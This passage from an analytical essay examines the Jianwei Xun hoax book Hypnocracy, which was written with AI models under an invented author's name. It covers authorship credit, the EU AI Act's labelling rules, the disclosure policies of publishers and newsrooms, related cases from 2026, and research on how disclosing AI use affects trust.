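None of Colamedici's readers had agreed to take part in an experiment; they thought they were buying philosophy. Psychologists sometimes mislead volunteers too, but their professional codes generally require a prior ethical review, a good reason why an honest design wouldn't work, and an explanation afterwards. Their subjects have at least signed up for a study, as had the thirty participants in the book's fictional Berlin experiment. According to MOW, the publishers, who stood to earn from the book, knew of the plan, but the buyers didn't. The harm to most buyers was small, perhaps the price of a short book and some embarrassment. It was larger for those who had lent Xun their credibility,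 such as the journalists at El País, who had to take down an article.

A confession on the last page would have kept much of the lesson. The text from The Walrus has a postscript that does this, so someone who reads to the end is fooled and finds out why within the hour. But a confession would have spoiled the public part, because the first reviewer to finish the book would have revealed that Xun was invented, and Xun could hardly have collected citations as a real person. So the defence holds only if the lesson lay in the reviews and citations. Even then, Colamedici could have told the truth to the editors who were about to publish Xun, or left out the false study, which a demonstration with a false author didn't need.

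As an experiment, the book also lacked a comparison. Tlon published it once, under one name, so nobody can say how the same text would have done under Colamedici's. Issuing two or more of the four versions to different readers would have tested that without any need to deceive a newspaper.

### Naming a model as co-author

Meeting the opposite demand, that Claude and ChatGPT share the byline, would have told readers less than a two-sentence note on how the book was written. A shared byline would have shown that AI was involved, which "Jianwei Xun" does not do for anyone who hasn't heard the story, but little else. It can't distinguish a model that drafted whole chapters from one that only raised objections, and that difference matters more than the brand of the system to a reader deciding how far to trust a passage. The note could say, for example, that Colamedici drew the argument from his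 own books, that the models criticised it and drafted some passages, and that he checked the result.

Authorship also involves obligations that a model can't take on. When a reader finds an invented study, somebody has to explain it, correct the next printing and perhaps give refunds. Claude could draft an apology, but it can't decide to withdraw the book. If it were listed as an author beside Colamedici, he could blame it for a false passage, and readers couldn't check without the logs. "Distributed" authorship has the same weakness, because it credits several contributors without settling who is responsible for errors, and this benefits the only contributor who can be held responsible.

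Kusnick imagined AI systems that would one day write whole scholarly books on their own initiative, and thought they would have as much right to a pen name as anyone else. In every account of the Xun case, however, Colamedici started the project and decided when it was finished, so the AI wasn't acting on its own initiative.

The argument over crediting the AI has also drawn attention away from some of the people involved. Capra attributes the book to AI and a "collective of participants" led by Colamedici, and MOW mentions others who assisted him, including Cornelio. Their contributions to the text are no clearer than those of the models, and the byline on Tlon's page now names Xun and Colamedici but none of the others.

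## Disclosure rules for books and journalism, tested on the case

El País made the most specific legal accusation against *Hypnocracy*. When the paper took down its article of 26 March 2025, Limón reported that Colamedici had broken EU law by never disclosing the AI's part in the book. He wrote that the EU's AI Act treats a failure to label AI-generated text, video or audio as a serious violation. La Voz repeated the legal point for Argentine readers.

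The accusation was wrong when El País made it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* dates the start of the Article 50 labelling duty to 2 August 2026, more than eighteen months after the book reached Italian shops. Publishers don't have to label what they issued before then. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's amending law of July 2026, left that date unchanged for publishers and only gave companies that already had AI systems on the market four more months to add machine-readable marks to their output.

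El País also made the duty sound much broader than it is, since the Act has never required a label on all AI text. The current wording of Article 50(4), reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, covers text that an AI system has written or altered, but only if somebody publishes it to inform people about "matters of public interest". Even then, the text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

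Withdrawing the article also had a limited effect. The Ecuadorian site Primicias carries Limón's *La dictadura digital y la nueva arquitectura de la realidad*, which appears to be a syndicated copy and still describes Xun as a philosopher from Hong Kong. A correction at the top of the original would have shown returning readers what was wrong, and partner sites could have copied the correction.

### If Tlon published the book today

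If the book were first published in December 2026, it would fall within the scope of Article 50(4). Under guidelines the European Commission (2026) issued in July, a text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, free or for money. It informs the public if it is meant to communicate "knowledge, opinions or facts", and matters of public interest include politics, democratic processes and cultural developments that people may debate. An essay on Trump, Musk and mass suggestion meets all of these conditions, whereas the guidelines exclude AI-generated fantasy novels. Colamedici wouldn't be exempt for having written much of the book himself, because the guidelines' examples of text that needs a label include a magazine-style article with only some AI-manipulated parts.

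Tlon would presumably claim the exemption for reviewed text. It could easily show editorial responsibility, whoever the author is, because it is the legal publisher. The European Commission asks only that the responsible person or company be easy to find, for instance in the book's colophon.

The review condition is harder. Someone with relevant knowledge has to examine the substance of the text, and the guidelines make fact-checking a minimum requirement. Colamedici is a philosopher and says he worked over the text closely, but he left in a Berlin experiment that he knew was invented. A regulator could argue that a reviewer who knowingly leaves in a false study hasn't fact-checked the text. Tlon could reply that the Act requires the text to be reviewed, not to be true, and that the fact-checking minimum appears only in the guidelines, which the Commission describes as a "first interpretation".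 I think Tlon has the better case on the wording of the Act, though the regulator does on the Commission's reading of it.

The Commission's voluntary code of practice on labelling, published in June 2026, wouldn't settle the matter. According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), newspapers and other media services that sign the code can rely on their existing editorial procedures to claim the exemption. Other signatories have to set up or maintain a suitable review policy. In either case the law relies on the editor to be honest, and at Tlon the editor was the person deceiving the readers.

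If Tlon lost, it would have to put a label at the start of the book and could face a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for a small company the lower of the two applies. But Tlon would only have to disclose on the label that AI had generated or manipulated the text. It could keep Xun's name on the cover and still present him as a Hong Kong-born author with a translator.

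The Act would do more about Xun's portrait, which was reportedly AI-generated, than about his invented name. The European Commission counts a realistic image of a person as a deepfake even if that person never existed, as long as they plausibly could have and viewers would take the image for authentic. The exemption for editorial review does not cover deepfakes. Works that are "evidently" artistic or fictional carry a lighter duty, but Xun's portrait was not evidently fictional before April 2025. A publisher that invented a philosopher today and gave him a newly generated photograph would therefore have to label the photograph, though perhaps not the book.

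### Contracts, shops and newsrooms

Publishers, retailers and journalists have also made rules of their own. They differ mostly in who learns about the AI.

| Rule | Who is told | What triggers it | Who checks | What it would have required in the Xun case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI clauses in publishing contracts | The publisher | AI-written text in a manuscript, as the contract defines it | The publisher | Colamedici would have had to inform his own company |
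| Amazon's self-publishing rule | Amazon, but not shoppers | AI-generated text, images or translations | Amazon | Nothing, unless Tlon had used the service |
| Authors Guild "Human Authored" mark | Readers | The author's decision to apply | Mainly the author, who signs a statement | Nothing, since the mark is optional |
| WIRED's ban | WIRED's editors | AI-written text in a story | WIRED's editors | Rejection of an essay by Xun, but not of an article about him |
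| Italian journalists' code | Readers | A journalist's own use of AI | The journalists' professional body | Nothing from newspapers that merely quoted Xun |

A contract clause protects a publisher from its author, so it would have been useless at Tlon, Colamedici's own publishing house. It could have helped foreign publishers such as Rosamerón, because a warranty about the text's origin would have forced Colamedici either to tell them the truth or lie in a contract. A clause that mentioned only AI would still have let him present the invented Xun as the author.

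Since 2023, Amazon has required authors who use Kindle Direct Publishing to declare AI-generated text, but not AI-assisted text. Text is AI-generated if a model drafted it, however heavily the author edits it, and AI-assisted if the author drafted it and used a model only to criticise or polish it. Under this rule, Colamedici would have had to declare any passages that Claude or ChatGPT drafted, even if he rewrote them thoroughly. But he would have made the declaration to Amazon, so the rule would not have changed the book Cimatti read.

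The Authors Guild, the American writers' association, introduced its mark in January 2025, the month *Ipnocrazia* came out. The mark certifies that a human wrote the text, but allows small uses of AI such as spell-checking. The book wouldn't have qualified if models drafted parts of it. But readers can't conclude much from a missing mark, because many human authors never apply for one, and an Italian philosophy book without an American certificate would have looked normal.

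The newsroom rules mostly cover journalists' own use of AI. WIRED adopted a strict one early. Nieman Lab (2023) quoted the policy of WIRED's then editor, Gideon Lichfield, that the magazine "does not publish stories with text generated by AI", and reported that staff had debated whether to allow AI for editing, headlines and brainstorming. The Italian journalists' code, in force since June 2025, permits AI but requires journalists to disclose it, specify what it contributed and check the sources. The *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), from Poynter in the United States, makes journalists responsible for everything they publish, whether or not they used AI.

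El País could have fully followed all three and still quoted Xun, because nobody has suggested that its reporter used AI. The relevant duty was the older one to check a source. A reporter who plans to build an article around a philosopher's concept can reasonably ask to speak to the philosopher. L'Espresso reportedly became suspicious when it tried to speak to Xun.

A ban on AI-generated text doesn't by itself expose an invented author either. In August 2025 WIRED admitted that it had published and then withdrawn a story by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard, who appears not to have existed and whose article was apparently AI-generated. The magazine's rule clearly prohibited the text, but it didn't help until somebody checked who had sent it.

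### Where readers find the notice

Two magazines that ran texts by Xun after the exposure put their disclosures in different places. Purple explained in a short note between the byline and the essay that Colamedici and language models had created Xun. The free preview on its website stops after a few lines but includes the note, so even people who can't read the full essay learn who wrote it.

The Walrus ran its excerpt in January 2026, nine months after the exposure, but told readers only in a postscript that Xun doesn't exist. In the copy on Unpublished, the postscript comes after Xun's byline, the Berlin experiment and a few thousand words on trance and power. A one-sentence AI disclaimer follows. The credit line below the disclaimer again describes the book as by Jianwei Xun and "translated by Andrea Colamedici", although readers have just learned that Colamedici made the text.

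Placement matters because many people don't finish long articles. Anyone who stopped halfway through the Walrus text would have believed that both the philosopher and the experiment were real, and could have told others about the experiment. Feeds and search results make this worse, since they usually show a headline and byline but not a postscript. I don't know of an experiment that compares these two notices, but it seems fairly obvious that a postscript would leave more readers misled.

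The EU has taken the same view for texts that need a label. Article 50(5) requires disclosure no later than the reader's first exposure, and the European Commission gives the start of a text as its example. If people are likely to start reading partway through, the Commission says an opening notice isn't enough and should be repeated later where possible. The Walrus published before the rule applied and presumably had an editor review the piece, so it probably broke no rule. Its postscript would still be a poor model for texts that need a label.

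Purple's note is also flawed, because it says that AI was involved but not what the AI did, and the rest of it promotes Xun. A better note of the same length would have said who drafted the essay and who checked it.

### Three cases from 2026

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book on how AI affects truth, came out in May 2026. Its acknowledgments disclosed that he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the parts of the book it examined. The technology journalist Kara Swisher "never said" the words attributed to her in the book. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to her own book weren't in it and were also wrong. Subtler errors included a genuine remark by Meredith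 Broussard that came from a radio interview, not the book cited, and a quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre that was only partly real.

Rosenbaum disclosed his use of AI in the acknowledgments, which is what most advocates of disclosure ask for, but his book still contained false quotations. Readers can easily miss the acknowledgments, but moving the notice to page one would not have corrected any of the quotations. A general statement that an author used AI gives readers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show which of several hundred sentences to doubt. "I checked every quotation against its source" would have been more useful, because a reviewer could have tested it in an afternoon.

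Rosenbaum, however, was a real author whom the newspaper could question. It contacted him on a Sunday and a Monday, and by Monday night he had admitted the errors, taken responsibility and promised corrections. Before April 2025, readers who doubted the Berlin experiment had no real author to ask. Rosenbaum also said his errors were accidental, whereas Colamedici invented his study on purpose. The New York Times had interviewed Colamedici about his hoax a year earlier but didn't mention Xun in its report.

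Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize winner, wrote the book's foreword, several well-known journalists recommended it, and WIRED ran an excerpt. As with *Hypnocracy*, respected people endorsed a text without verifying its evidence, but this time the author was real and the use of AI was disclosed.

The critic Alex Preston used AI on a book review for The New York Times without disclosing it. Readers of a review rely on the critic having read the book and formed the judgement themselves, so AI drafting matters more here than in a weather report. Article 50(4) would be little help, because it exempts a newspaper review from labelling if an editor has properly examined it, even if the editor doesn't know that AI wrote part of it. A rule requiring critics to tell their editors about AI use would address this more directly. It would also have to cover freelancers, since editors don't see them work.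 Cimatti made a different kind of mistake about Xun, because he read the book and thought about it but was deceived about its author.

The dispute over Thélyson Orélien's novel was about whether there was anything to disclose. A detector's result led to an accusation that AI had written it, which Orélien denied. The author of the horror novel that Hachette withdrew had denied a similar charge. Disclosure rules depend on somebody knowing the truth and being made to tell it. A signed certificate adds little to an author's denial, because it rests on the same person's word.

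A detector alone can't settle such a dispute. If publishers ran a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written novels on 10,000 of them, it would flag about a hundred. Drafts, notes and dated versions are better evidence, and publishers could ask for them before a book comes out rather than after an accusation.

### Whether disclosure rewards silence

The main practical objection to all these rules is that they penalize honest people. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants, most of whom judged someone in a work setting who either disclosed using AI or didn't. Disclosure lowered trust across the settings. Trust fell by about 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, 18% when investors learned that a firm had used it in advertising, and 20% when clients learned that a designer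 had used it. The effect persisted when the disclosure was worded more softly and when it was compulsory. If readers react the same way to authors, authors have a good reason not to disclose.

The experiments have limits as evidence about books. Students expect a professor to grade their work personally, but readers may not expect the same of a philosopher writing an essay. The experiments also measured trust in the person, which isn't the same as whether people accept what the person says. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, a 2025 paper by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, tested something closer to *Hypnocracy*. It showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, which were labelled as the work of an AI, labelled as the work of a human expert, or left unlabelled. The arguments moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average,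 and the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive they were.

Together, the two results suggest that Colamedici could have credited Claude and ChatGPT and still persuaded people about hypnocracy, though some might have thought less of him. This is encouraging for writers who want to be honest, but it also means that labels may not protect readers from bad arguments.

Supporters of disclosure can also reply with Schilke and Reimann's own finding that people lost more trust when somebody else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. Whether authors are better off disclosing depends on their chance of getting caught. If exposure destroys twice as much trust as disclosure, authors whose chance of exposure is below one half still lose less trust on average by staying silent. Most authors who use AI quietly probably face much lower odds than that, so a rule without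 checks will mainly burden people who would have told the truth anyway.

Some of the trust lost through disclosure was never deserved. If clients pay a designer more because they wrongly believe the work is all done by hand, disclosure removes an advantage that came from the clients' mistake. The penalty is unfair when people mark down good work merely because it involved AI. A specific note explaining what the author did and checked can reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

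Colamedici's case complicates both sides' arguments. After L'Espresso exposed him, which he may have allowed, he gained foreign editions, invitations and a second book under Xun's name. He surely lost the trust of some readers and editors. But the experiments measured trust, not attention, and an author can benefit from a scandal even when fewer people believe him.
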